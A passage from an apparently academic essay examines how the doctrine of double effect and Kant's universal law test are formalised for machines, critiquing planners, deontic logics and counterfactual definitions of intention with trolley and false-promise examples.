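Version 1 is the model that Lindner and colleagues use, and the man's death in it is a means, as before. Version 2 splits version 1's single fact into a neutral one, worth 0, and a bad one, worth −1. The program now deletes only "the man is dead". His body still blocks the track and the five live, so his death is a side effect. This result follows from the definition but does not appear in Lindner and colleagues' paper.

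The utilitarian totals are the same in both versions. Double effect now rules out the push in version 2 only because the action is labeled −1. If a programmer considers pushing neutral in itself and labels it 0, the program permits shoving the man off the bridge.

The simulated situation after the deletion is absurd, because the man is alive even though his body has just stopped a trolley. But the definition does not require the situation to be physically possible.

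A more realistic model does not help. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) criticises models in which pulling the lever kills the man directly. If a hitman shot him before the trolley turned, such a model would still attribute his death to the person at the lever. The paper recommends that the agent's actions change only the trolley's movement, and that any deaths follow from that movement. In the footbridge case, the push would then only put the man on the track, where the trolley kills him. But in Lindner and colleagues' definition, a plan contains only the agent's own actions, and the program deletes only the effects of those actions. Read literally, the definition does not let the program delete the man's death, which is now an effect of the trolley's movement, so the death cannot count as a means even if the plan depends on it.

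### Proposed repairs

Foot considered treating anything very close to the agent's aim as part of that aim. A programmer might implement this by classifying a harm as a means whenever it inevitably accompanies a means. In version 2, the man's death inevitably accompanies his body's blocking the track, so the push fails again. But the switch fails too, because diverting the trolley onto the side track is a means to saving the five, and the death of the man there inevitably follows. The programmer would have to specify which inevitable harms are close enough to count, a question Foot found difficult. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have made several proposals, but no clear solution has emerged.

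Govindarajulu and Bringsjord avoid the split fact by removing things instead of facts. Their program tests whether a harm is a means by removing everything the harm involves and checking whether the good effect still occurs. In the footbridge case, it removes the man, so nothing stops the trolley and the five die, however many facts the programmer used to describe him. In the switch case, the five still survive when the program removes the man on the side track.

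They acknowledge that this test becomes less intuitive when the two effects involve the same thing. If somebody hits a window with a bat and the window breaks, removing the window makes the breakage impossible, whatever role the blow played. In medicine this would cause serious mistakes. If a drug cures a patient and also makes her sick, the test counts her sickness as a means to her recovery, because the sickness involves the patient and there is no cure without her.

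For simple planners, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketch another test. If one action requires a certain fact, that fact counts as a means to anything a later action produces. Lindner and colleagues object that different actions can serve different parts of a goal. A robot might open a door, fetch a parcel, and then water the plants. By this test, the open door is a means to watering the plants, even though the robot needed it only to fetch the parcel.

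In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) revised the doctrine to count against any choice in which the agent directly intends to affect somebody in a way that will harm that person, even if the harm itself is of no use to the agent. He defended this version by arguing that such choices treat the victim as available for the agent's purposes. The bomber and the explorers can no longer excuse themselves, because they intend to do something to their victims, and that kills them.

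To apply Quinn's version, a program would need a record of which person each fact concerns. It would then search for a fact about a person that is a means to the goal and also contributes to that person's harm. In the footbridge case, the man's presence on the track is such a fact, provided the model includes the fact that the trolley kills whoever is there. In the switch case, no fact about the man on the side track helps save the five.

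Quinn's version also covers some actions that most people admire. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades deliberately involves himself in something that harms him, and his plan depends on that involvement. Traditional defenders of double effect say he merely foresees his death. Shelly Kagan replies that if somebody else had shoved him onto the grenade, everyone would say the shover intended the harm. Quinn does not forbid such actions outright, but he requires a greater benefit to justify them than he would if the harm were indirect.

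Moral judgement may also influence the programmer who chooses the facts. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent who diverts a trolley from a rare wildflower onto a workman. Anyone who says that this agent intended the workman's death, but that the bystander who diverts a trolley to save five people did not intend the one death, is judging the same causal structure in two ways. A programmer with the same tendency might choose a fact for the footbridge case because pushing seems wrong, and then take the program's verdict as confirmation that it is.

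### The loop and the doctrine of triple effect

In the loop, a variant of the switch also from Thomson's 1985 article, pulling the lever uses a man to stop the trolley without anyone laying hands on him. The side track curves back and rejoins the main track ahead of the five, so the trolley would still reach them if the man's body did not stop it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) report in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* that people typically find pulling the lever less permissible here than without the loop. Thomson could not believe that an extra piece of track made such a moral difference.

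The deletion test's answer depends on how the case is modelled. If the trolley's movement kills the man, there is again nothing to delete under the literal definition, so his death counts as a side effect. A programmer could extend the test to effects of the trolley's movement. His death would then count as a means if the model stops the trolley when "the man is dead", but as a side effect if it stops the trolley when "the body is in the way". The answer from Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test varies less with the model. Without the man, the trolley runs round the loop and kills the five, so his death counts as a means.

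Some philosophers still want to allow pulling the lever. Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect, which distinguishes acting *in order to* bring about a harm from acting *because* the harm will occur. The person at the lever turns the trolley to get it away from the five. He would not do this if the trolley were going to come back around and kill them, so he acts because it will hit the man, but he need not be aiming to hit him. Kamm's doctrine permits some harms that serve as means, as long as the agent does not intend them.

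Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's system has separate conditions on intention and on means, so a programmer can obtain triple effect by dropping the condition on means. They describe their version of double effect as the stronger doctrine, which includes triple effect. They did not simulate the loop, but in their footbridge simulation, pushing the man failed only the condition on means. Dropping that condition is a problem because the program would then permit the push.

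This happens because the program derives the agent's intention from its duty and has no rule for Foot's view that someone who intends an end also intends the means he has chosen. A program for triple effect would need such a rule for the footbridge case but an exception for the loop case, so it would have to represent Kamm's distinction instead of merely omitting a condition.

### Systems without a declared goal

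A classical planner has a declared goal, but a system that has learned its behaviour from rewards often has none. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require access to a system's intentions and the prohibitions that apply to it before certifying its behaviour. They consider certification impossible for a system that reveals only its inputs and outputs. Someone could ask the system what it intends, but the check would then depend on an honest answer. For systems that maximise a reward, they suggest adding explicit goals and breaking each state into separate facts to distinguish good effects from bad ones.

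*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers an especially difficult case, a system that learns what to do in each state without learning a model of what its actions lead to. The paper uses the philosopher Antony Duff's definition of intent, under which a person intends a result if he wants it, believes his action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. This definition does not explicitly require planning. A reward for the result might count as wanting it, and training makes the actions that led to it more frequent, which resembles acting on a belief. The paper concedes that this may stretch the word "belief" too far, because a system without a model does not know whether the result is possible in its current state.

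Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of intention. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), Shoham and Leyton-Brown called the attempt to define it formally "the road to hell" in their standard textbook on multiagent systems. Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) lists requirements for a definition. The agent must act, the action must cause the result, and the agent must foresee it. Success should not matter, since someone who shoots and misses still intended to hit.

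### Calculating what an agent intends

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention by a counterfactual test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have chosen the action had the action made no difference to that outcome. To calculate this, they assume that the agent maximises expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Let *EU* be expected utility, *a* the chosen action, *a′* an alternative and *O* a variable, such as whether the five live. The agent intends to affect *O* if

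*EU*(*a*) ≤ *EU*(*a′*, with *O* fixed at the value that *a* would give it)

for some alternative *a′*. In other words, if the agent could have this part of the result for free, it would no longer have a reason to prefer *a*. The full definition also covers sets of variables, and requires that the set contain none that is superfluous. Finally, the agent intends a particular value of *O* if *a* can produce that value and the agent likes it at least as much as any other value that *a* could produce.

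At the switch, pulling the lever is worth 4. If the five are fixed as alive, doing nothing also leaves the one man alive and is worth 5 + 1 = 6. That is more than 4, so the agent intends to save the five. If the man on the side track is fixed as dead, doing nothing is worth −5 − 1 = −6, which is less than 4, so the agent does not intend his death.

Under this definition, whether the agent in the footbridge case intends the man's death again depends on the model. Suppose the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, and the trolley stops only if it hits him. With the hit fixed, not pushing is worth 5 − 1 = 4, the same as pushing, so the agent intends the hit. With only the death fixed, the trolley does not stop and not pushing is worth −6, so the agent does not intend the death. If a single variable covered both the hit and the death, the agent would intend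 the death. The definition therefore does not avoid the closeness problem.

This definition allows an agent to intend an outcome it does not believe it can influence. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) builds on the definition and corrects this flaw. It compares policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. An agent intentionally causes an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some alternative policy just as good for the agent. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises two results that follow. An agent can intentionally cause only outcomes that it can influence, and its action is an actual cause of any outcome it intentionally causes.

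Ward and colleagues define intention both subjectively and behaviourally. The subjective definition uses the agent's own utilities and model of what causes what. The behavioural definition uses what the agent would do if the outcome were certain to happen. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent chooses optimally across changed circumstances and adapts its behaviour only to gain utility.

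A variation on the footbridge case shows how the behavioural version works. If the five were already safe, the agent would not push the heavy man, so it intends to save them. If he had already died of a heart attack on the bridge, the agent would still push his body onto the track. Since the agent acts the same way when his death is guaranteed, by this test it does not intend his death. An experimenter can establish this from behaviour alone, but this conclusion is the same excuse that the explorers gave in Foot's cave.

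The definitions need the following information:

| Approach | What counts as intended | What somebody must know about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Planner of Lindner and colleagues | The declared goal; the deletion test finds the means | Its goal and what its actions do |
| Calculus of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | Whatever the program can derive from the agent's duties | Its duties, knowledge and beliefs |
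| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | An outcome without which the action loses its advantage | Its probabilities for different causal models, its utilities and its alternatives |
| Ward and colleagues, subjective | An outcome whose guarantee would make another policy just as good | Its own causal model, its utilities and its alternative policies |
| Ward and colleagues, behavioural | An outcome whose guarantee would change its behaviour | How it would behave in changed circumstances |

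The last row seems the most promising for learned systems, but observing a system in its usual environment may not be enough. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments work in ordinary patients, and constructs two internal models that fit all of these data equally well. For patients whose blood pressure is raised by a second drug, the first model gives the two treatments average scores of 0.2 and 0.8, while the second gives them 0.8 and 0.4. An observer who has seen the AI treat only ordinary patients cannot tell which treatment it would choose for these patients. The paper also proves that an observer cannot determine from behaviour alone how much harm an AI believes its decisions cause. Double effect depends on what the agent foresees, so this limit affects side effects as well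 as means.

Criminal law can treat oblique intent, in which an agent foresees a consequence but does not aim at it, as a serious form of intent alongside direct intent, whereas double effect depends on keeping the two apart. Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to somebody who plants a bomb on a plane, and extends it to cover oblique intent. Lawyers and computer scientists continue to work on the subject together, and Halpern and Friedenberg presented *Intents in Actions* (2025) at a conference on AI and law.

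### Does permissibility depend on intention at all?

Thomson and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argue that whether an act is permissible does not depend on the agent's intention. Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, sets out two of their cases. In the first, a dying patient in great pain asks for the only drug that will relieve it, which will also kill him. Thomson and Scanlon find it implausible that the doctor may give the drug if she intends only to relieve the pain, but may not if she intends to relieve it by causing death. In the second, an air force commander proposes a raid that will destroy a munitions plant and kill civilians, and the deaths will probably weaken public support for the war. A prime minister deciding whether the raid was permissible would not ask the commander which of these effects he intended.

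Scanlon thinks intentions still matter to an act's meaning, which is what the agent's reasons for acting signify to other people, and to the blame the agent deserves. He separates both from permissibility, which he says usually depends on what the agent could foresee and on whether others could reasonably reject a principle that allowed the act. A doctor who wanted the patient dead might therefore deserve blame for an act that was permissible.

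The air raid is easy to express as a planning problem. A single action destroys the plant and kills the civilians, and public support then falls if the civilians are dead. If the declared goal is "the plant is destroyed", deleting the deaths still leaves the plant destroyed, so they are a side effect. If the declared goal is "public support has fallen", deleting the deaths leaves public support intact, so they are a means. The program may permit the first raid and must forbid the second, although the bombs, casualties and total are the same. An operator who wants to demoralise the public can therefore get the raid approved by entering the plant's destruction as the goal.

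Ralph Wedgwood defends a non-absolute version of the doctrine and replies that Scanlon attacks only the absolute one. He adds that Scanlon confuses intention with motivation, which includes all the desires, emotions and beliefs that lead to an action. Wołk rejects this second charge because Scanlon had analysed motivation in an earlier book. Wołk also argues that Scanlon's theory of permissibility could survive even if Scanlon's criticism of double effect failed.

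Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen separates motive from means with two more pilots. One stands to profit from bombing civilians but ignores this and bombs them only to end the war and save lives overall. The other bombs an ammunition factory and does not care about the civilians nearby. The first has the better motive, but only he uses deaths as a means. Double effect concerns the role of the deaths in the plan, so it is not refuted if the second pilot's raid is permissible despite his bad motive. This reply does not settle the prime minister's case, because the plan in that case can be read in two ways.

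A defender can answer that case by looking beyond a single raid. Suppose the civilians leave town the night before. The planner who wants to destroy the plant still bombs it, but the one who wants to reduce public support has to look for civilians elsewhere. Thomson and Scanlon hold the consequences of the two raids fixed, but running the two planners for a year would have considerably different consequences. Anyone choosing between them therefore has good reason to find out what each is aiming at. Scanlon could accept this as a judgement about the planners and still deny that it makes either raid impermissible.

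## How is Kant's universal law test turned into a procedure?

Like the doctrine of double effect, the universal law test depends on the agent's purpose, but it does not sort harms into means and side effects. A maxim passes only if the agent can will it as a law for everyone without contradiction. Computers are good at finding contradictions between precise statements, but the programmer must first decide which statements a bad maxim brings into conflict, and Kant's wording supports more than one answer.

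### What counts as a contradiction?

Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, compares three readings of "contradiction" in Kant's test. On the *logical* reading, a maxim fails if the act becomes inconceivable once everyone acts on the maxim. If everyone borrowed money on false promises, promising to repay would die out, so the borrower would have to imagine making a kind of promise that no longer exists.

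This works for promises because they depend on a convention. Killing depends only on the laws of nature, so it stays possible however many people do it. Korsgaard imagines a mother who kills children who cry more than average at night, to get enough sleep. A world where every such mother did this would be horrible but conceivable. Paul Dietrichson, who defended the logical reading, answered a similar case by appealing to maxims that people can conceive of as universal laws but cannot will. In the *Groundwork*, however, Kant linked those maxims to wide duties, such as the duty to help others, which leave the agent some choice about how much to do, while the duty not to kill a child leaves no such choice.

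On the *teleological* reading, a maxim fails if it conflicts with a natural purpose. Kant argued this way about suicide. He thought self-love exists to preserve life, so a system of nature in which it drove people to kill themselves would contradict itself. Korsgaard objects that a person who wants to die doesn't need the instinct of self-preservation to work, and can consistently give up both the instinct and its purpose. The reading therefore has to assume purposes that the agent may not share.

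Korsgaard defends the *practical* reading, on which a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve the agent's purpose once everyone used it for that purpose. The borrower wants money, but if everyone borrowed on false promises, lenders would expect lies and would not lend. The maxim already includes his purpose, so nobody has to add one.

The practical reading also rules out some killings. Suppose a man murders a rival to get a job. He wants to hold the job securely, but if everyone killed for jobs, somebody who wanted his would kill him. Korsgaard calls this a silly example and admits that a great deal depends on how the purpose is described. If the man only wanted his rival dead, universal killing would not frustrate that purpose. For the same reason, she has trouble finding a contradiction in killing for revenge, or in suicide to escape misery.

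| Reading | A maxim fails if, once everyone acts on it, ... | False promise | Killing a rival for a job | Killing for revenge | Suicide to escape misery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | the act becomes inconceivable | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Teleological | something no longer serves its natural purpose | Fails, if trust is such a purpose | Fails, if happiness is such a purpose | Fails, if happiness is such a purpose | Fails, if self-preservation is such a purpose |
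| Practical | the act no longer achieves the agent's purpose | Fails | Fails, if he wants to keep the job | Passes | Passes |

The practical reading also answers two old objections. Hegel complained that the test is empty, because a world without promises or property contains no contradiction. Korsgaard replies that the borrower contradicts himself by willing a world without promises while planning to use a promise. F. H. Bradley complained that the test is too strict, because if everyone helped the poor, there would be no poor people to help. But someone who helps the poor wants them to have relief, and they would have it in that world.

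*On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative* (Stapleford, 2007) argues that the logical reading is more faithful to Kant's text than the practical reading. *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (Kleingeld, 2017) points out that Kant wrote of maxims that contradict *themselves*, whereas a frustrated purpose is not obviously a self-contradiction. Kleingeld stresses the word "simultaneously" in Kant's formula. The borrower has to will the maxim as his own and, at the same time, as a universal law. He would then will both that he gets money by a false promise and that he lives in a world where nobody can.

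### Why equal permission is not enough

Moshe Kroy published a partial formalisation of the universal law test and the formula of humanity in 1976. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) describes its central idea as the claim that an act permissible for one person is permissible for everyone. Olson considers this closer to the Golden Rule, that people should not do to others what they would not want done to themselves. Kroy's principle rules out a borrower who claims a special right to lie, but not one who allows everyone else to lie too, because it does not test whether the lie would still work if everyone told it.

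To apply the universal law test, a machine has to reason about how people react. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) considers three ways it might do this. Under *mere consistency*, the machine deduces its actions directly from the facts. *Commonsense practical reasoning* uses nonmonotonic logic, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. For example, a machine might conclude that a lender will believe a promise, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that the borrower is a known cheat. Under *coherency*, deliberation resembles belief revision, in which a reasoner who accepts a new statement gives up old ones until the rest fit together.

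### A maxim that defeats itself

Singh adopts the practical reading and writes it in dyadic deontic logic, in which O{A|B} means that A is obligatory in context B. Obligations in this logic can lapse when the context changes, which is her answer to the need for nonmonotonic reasoning that Powers had raised. She represents a maxim as a triple (C, A, G), meaning "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G", and builds up the test as follows:

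- An agent *wills* the maxim if he does A in every world in which C holds.
- The maxim is *effective* for him if G holds exactly when he wills the maxim.
- The maxim is *not universalisable* if it is ineffective once everyone wills it.
- A maxim that is not universalisable is prohibited.

She added this test as an axiom to an existing library for Isabelle, an interactive theorem prover (a program that checks proofs and can search for them). The addition took about 100 lines of code. Nitpick, a tool that looks for counterexamples, showed that the axiom does not already follow from the underlying logic. It also found a model in which all the axioms hold, so the extended logic is consistent.

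To keep the formalized test consistent, Singh had to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". She had not found this restriction in the philosophical literature, but she argues that such a maxim could not guide anyone's action anyway.

Singh's first application distinguishes lies from jokes. In both, the speaker knowingly says something false, but only a liar's goal requires somebody to believe it. She also assumes that if everyone tells a particular falsehood, nobody believes it. From these definitions and this assumption, she uses Isabelle to prove that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible.

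The assumption about trust is hard to dispute because it covers only the extreme case in which everyone tells the same lie. That case arises because Singh attaches circumstances to a whole world rather than to individual people. If "I am short of money" is true in a world, everyone there who wills the maxim makes the false promise, including the lenders. Her model therefore does not represent a society in which some people are short of money and others have money to lend.

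The second application is the murderer at the door, who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Critics have argued that the universal law test forbids lying to him, because if everyone told such lies, murderers would not believe them. Korsgaard replied in a later article that the murderer is himself a liar, because he has to conceal his intentions, so the maxim is one of lying to a liar. Singh writes down the assumptions behind this reply and uses Isabelle to prove that the lie is permissible. But a comment in Singh's code notes that the common-sense assumptions are too weak to produce a prohibition and that the proof does not use them, so the proof reaches Korsgaard's conclusion without following her argument.

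Singh also wrote eight tests of faithfulness to Kant. The underlying logic without her axiom passes none, and Kroy's version, which she programmed in Isabelle, passes two. His principle adds something to the underlying logic, and it makes an obligation for one person an obligation for all. It fails the tests of whether

- obligations can never contradict each other;
- being obliged to do A and B together is the same as being obliged to do each;
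- acts that not everyone could perform are prohibited;
- the input is a maxim and not just an act;
- the logic can prohibit acts that depend on a convention, such as false promising;
- the logic can prohibit natural acts, such as killing.

Her version passes all eight tests, but she chose the tests and checked her work against them as she wrote it, so the perfect score shows that she met her own specification. Two of the tests come directly from the practical reading, which she describes as close to settled among Kant scholars. The papers by Stapleford and Kleingeld suggest it is still disputed.

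### Leaving the facts to observation

Singh writes the facts about trust into her program. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, prefer to have logic produce a factual question and let observation answer it. They describe an *action plan* as a set of reasons C that an agent *a* takes to justify an act A. The plan satisfies their generalisation principle if

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

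The symbol ◇ₐ means that *a* can rationally believe what follows, P means that what follows is physically possible, and ⇒ₓ means that *x* treats the reasons as justifying the act. In words, *a* must be able to rationally believe that everyone could act on these reasons while the reasons still applied to *a* and *a* acted on them.

In one example, a shopper steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone stole for these reasons, the shop would install security measures and he could no longer get away with it. A researcher could check this by asking shop owners how they would react to widespread theft. In another example, an ambulance driver uses the siren whenever it would shorten the journey, even without an emergency. This plan fails the test if observation shows that other drivers would ignore sirens once every ambulance used them this way.

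*Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) applies an earlier form of the principle to lying whenever deception is convenient. If everyone did so, nobody would believe the lies. The paper treats the programmer as the moral agent, who has to ask whether he may put a given rule into the machine.

Kim and colleagues use the notation of modal logic without defining rules of proof, so a theorem prover could not work on their formula as it stands. The formula also permits the theft if "possible" is taken literally. No law of physics forces a shop to protect its watches, so it is physically possible for everyone to steal and for this thief still to get away with it.

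Kim and colleagues evidently mean what shops would really do, since they suggest asking the owners. But on that interpretation the formula can forbid charity. Suppose a man gives money because his neighbour is poor and he can afford to help, and suppose poverty would disappear if everyone gave for these reasons. His reason for giving would then no longer apply, and his plan would fail just as the thief's does. This is Bradley's objection again. Korsgaard's reply does not help, because the formula tests whether the agent's reasons would still apply, not whether his purpose would be achieved. Both results follow from the published formula, but Kim and colleagues discuss neither.

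### The false promise as a proof

Olson's system, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, does have rules of proof, and he states the agent's purpose explicitly. He also ties effectiveness to causation by requiring that an agent who acts for a purpose take the act to cause that purpose. Singh's definition requires only that the goal hold exactly when the agent wills the maxim, which could happen by coincidence.

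His example is Karli, who wants money to travel and considers making her friend Jan a false promise to repay it. In simplified notation, the inputs are:

```
Maxim          For( Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli) )

Universal law  for every x:  if Wills(x, HasTravelMoney(x)),
                             then for some y: Does(x, falsePromise(y))

Fact 1         for some x other than karli:  Wills(x, HasTravelMoney(x))

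Fact 2         for all x, y:  if Causes(Does(x, promise(y)), HasTravelMoney(x)),
                              then BelievesPromise(y)

Fact 3         for every y:   if BelievesPromise(y),
                              then nobody makes anybody a false promise
```

The program turns the maxim into a universal law by replacing names. The agent's own name and any names in the purpose become "everyone", and other names in the act become "someone". Karli therefore becomes every person who wants travel money, and Jan becomes some lender. Olson leaves circumstances out of the maxim because an agent could tailor them to get the verdict it wants.

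The proof needs three rules about willing. Under the *consistency* rule, an agent who wills something does not will its opposite. Under the *closure* rule, an agent who wills something also wills whatever it implies. Under the third rule, an agent who acts for a purpose believes that the act brings it about. A maxim is permissible exactly when no contradiction follows from the background facts and the agent's willing both the maxim and its universal law. A program can therefore reject a maxim as soon as it finds a contradiction, but to approve one it would have to show that no contradiction follows.

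The contradiction arises in five steps:

1. Karli wills the universal law. By fact 1, somebody else wants travel money, and under the law that person makes a false promise. By closure, Karli wills a world in which somebody makes a false promise.
2. By fact 3, nobody in such a world believes promises to repay, so Karli wills that as well.
3. By fact 2, promising to repay does not get anybody travel money if lenders do not believe it. This includes Karli's promise to Jan, so she wills that her false promise does *not* cause her to have the money.
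4. Karli also wills her own maxim. Since she would be acting for a purpose, she wills that her false promise *does* cause her to have the money.
5. By consistency, she cannot will both, so her maxim is impermissible.

The practical reading has become a plain contradiction of the kind Kleingeld looks for in Kant, in which one person wills something and its opposite at the same time. None of the three facts includes the claim that lying is wrong, but the verdict depends on them, and fact 3 is much stronger than it looks.

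### One liar is enough

Under Fact 3, lenders can believe promises only if nobody ever makes a false one. Suppose Lou has made a false promise, and Karli now wants to borrow money and intends to repay it. Her new maxim is "I will make Jan a promise to repay in order to have money to travel".

Given Lou's lie, fact 3 implies that nobody believes promises to repay, so by fact 2, promising does not cause anybody to have travel money. This follows from the background facts alone, so by closure Karli wills it. But if she wills her honest maxim, she also wills that her promise causes her to have the money. This is the same contradiction as before, so one liar anywhere makes honest borrowing impermissible for everyone. Olson does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from his published rules and facts.

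Fact 3 also makes the universal law unnecessary in the original proof. In Olson's logic, acting on a maxim implies performing the act, so when Karli wills her dishonest maxim, she wills a world with at least one false promise, her own. By facts 3 and 2, this promise does not get her the money, although her maxim requires that it does. The contradiction arises even if nobody copies her, so the proof does not depend on what would happen if everyone lied. This conclusion is also derived from Olson's rules.

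Real practices such as promising can survive some violations, as Korsgaard notes and as Olson also says, crediting Powers. Korsgaard writes that people believe promises only if they are *normally* true. The ordinary quantifiers "all" and "some" cannot express this tolerance for exceptions, so Olson plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most".

If fact 3 used "most", lenders would believe promises to repay only if most of them were true. Lou's lie would then not harm honest borrowers, and Karli's lie would no longer defeat itself. But the proof would also need a stronger version of fact 1, because one other person who wants travel money cannot make most promises false. The programmer would therefore have to know how many people share Karli's purpose.

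Suppose that 1,000 people ask for loans, each promising to repay, and that 100 of them want the money for travel. If Karli's purpose is described as getting money for travel, only those 100 lie. The other 900 promises are still true, so lenders go on lending and her false promise passes the test. If her purpose is described simply as getting money, all 1,000 borrowers share it, every promise is false, and her maxim fails. The repaired test would therefore permit or forbid the same lie depending on how broadly somebody describes her reason for telling it.

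Singh's assumption about trust has the opposite weakness from fact 3. It applies only when everyone lies, so Lou's lie does not trigger it, but neither would 999 false promises out of 1,000. A realistic assumption would fall somewhere in between, and the programmer would need evidence about how much dishonesty lenders tolerate.

### Perfect and imperfect duties

Fact 3 is specific to promising, so the universal law might still be necessary in Olson's other cases. In one, based on Korsgaard's job-seeker, Karli plans to murder a rival candidate to be hired over that person and to hold the job securely. The proof relies on two facts: murder achieves this purpose only if nobody murders the murderer, and somebody else wants to be hired over Karli. Under the universal law, that person murders Karli, so her crime no longer gets her a secure job. This proof does need the universal law, because nothing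 in Karli's own plan makes her a victim.

In the other case, Karli decides never to help anyone so that she has more time for leisure. Olson assumes that everyone wants leisure and that nobody stays alive without help from somebody else. If everyone who wants leisure refuses to help, nobody helps Karli, so she wills a world in which she is not alive. But his logic also has a rule that only a living agent can will anything, so by willing her maxim she also wills that she is alive, which conflicts with willing a world in which she is not.

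Olson uses these cases to formalise Kant's distinction between two kinds of duty. The false promise and the murder each produce a contradiction about the maxim's own purpose, because the act both would and would not achieve it. Kantians call this a *contradiction in conception*, and it yields a *perfect duty*, which specifies exactly what Karli must not do. Refusing to help produces a contradiction about something every will requires, in this case being alive. This is a *contradiction in the will*, and it yields an *imperfect duty*, under which Karli must help people sometimes and to some extent, but may choose whom and when.

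Olson defines an act as obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. He keeps the same purpose when he turns the prohibition into a duty, so his theorem literally states something odd, that Karli must help somebody *in order to have leisure time*.

Olson's factual assumptions also blur the distinction between a world that cannot exist and one that nobody could will to be part of. As *About the Groundwork* explains, Kant thought that a world in which nobody helps anybody could exist, although nobody could will to be part of it. In Olson's version it could not exist. Everyone in it wants leisure, so everyone is alive, so somebody helps each of them, yet under the universal law nobody helps. This contradiction arises before Karli wills anything. Olson concedes in a footnote that people need help only at some times and places, but his logic cannot refer to times.

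The rule that an agent must be alive to will anything would also let the logic cover killings for revenge, which the practical reading has trouble with. Suppose that Karli plans to kill an enemy just to have the enemy dead, and that somebody else wants Karli dead. Olson could hardly object to the second assumption, since he defends a similar one in the job case by saying that Karli can never be certain it is false. Under the universal law, everyone who wants a person dead kills that person, so somebody kills Karli. She therefore wills that she is dead, which contradicts the requirement that she be alive.

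The maxim fails in the same way as refusing to help, so the duty not to kill for revenge would be imperfect, and Karli would have to observe it only sometimes and to some extent. Korsgaard rejected Dietrichson's treatment of the murdered child for this reason. Like the point about the world without help, this result follows from Olson's rules but does not appear in his paper.

### An agent that wills everything it foresees

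Each of these proofs relies on closure. Olson defends this rule by arguing that an agent who is committed to a state of affairs and knows what it entails must be committed to that too. This seems fair in Karli's case. She does not aim to destroy trust in promises, but if she wills that everyone lies, she can hardly deny that she is committed to the result.

The trolley cases show what else the rule implies. Suppose that a bystander throws the switch in order to save the five. In Olson's notation, the maxim is

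```
For( Does(bystander, throwSwitch), FiveAlive )
```

Willing this maxim implies willing the act. The background facts include the causal law that throwing the switch kills the man on the side track, so the act implies his death. By closure, the bystander wills that the man dies. On the footbridge, pushing the man likewise implies his death, so the agent wills that death too.

Double effect depends on treating the two deaths differently, but under an operator that satisfies closure, every harm the agent foresees counts as intended. If a programmer used Olson's "Wills" to check Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's conditions, under which the agent may not intend any bad effect, both the switch and the push would fail.

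Under the rule, an agent also wills events that it does not cause. If a statement is among the background facts, everything implies it, so an agent who wills anything also wills that statement. A robot that wills to rescue five survivors of an earthquake would also will the 1,000 deaths that occurred before it arrived. Double effect would then forbid every action in any world that contains a known harm. These results also follow from the published rules, but Olson does not apply his logic to double effect, and for his own purpose it does not matter if Karli's will includes things that she does not want.

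A program that applies both principles therefore needs separate operators for them. The universal law test has to include the consequences of what the agent wills, even unwelcome ones, whereas double effect has to include only the agent's ends and chosen means. A programmer could keep "Wills", with closure, for whatever the agent is committed to, and add "Intends", without closure, for its ends and chosen means. The agent would then will everything it intends, but not the reverse.

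The programmer could also remove closure from Olson's test. By Korsgaard's definition, a will contradicts itself if it wills both *x* and not-*x*, or if it wills things that *imply* both. A program could therefore put the maxim, its universal law and the background facts into one imagined world and check whether that world is consistent. With Olson's facts, the false promise, the murder and the refusal to help all still fail the test. The collapse of promising would then happen in the imagined world, and the program would not have to count it among the things Karli wills.

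## Who decides how the action under test is described?

Each proof about Karli starts from a maxim that Olson typed in, and he could have typed a different one. Karli's promise to repay Jan can be truthfully described as making a false promise to get money, making a false promise to get money for travel, or saying a few words to a friend. The universal law test applies to the maxim, not the act itself, so its verdict can change with the description. *The problem of relevant act descriptions* (2014) points out that not every act falls under a single principle, so testing one principle may not settle whether the act is permissible.

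Elizabeth Anscombe made this objection famous in 1958. Onora O'Neill's *Acting on Principle* quotes her complaint that Kant's rule is useless until somebody stipulates what may go into a maxim. Anscombe made the same complaint about John Stuart Mill, whose utilitarianism relies on principles about kinds of act, such as murder and theft. The objection doesn't apply to simple utilitarian counting. Timmons (1997), in *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions*, cites David Lyons's observation that an act has the same utility however anyone describes it. O'Neill suspects that simple counting still has a similar problem, because somebody has to list the agent's options before comparing their totals.

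### Harmless maxims that fail and wrong ones that pass

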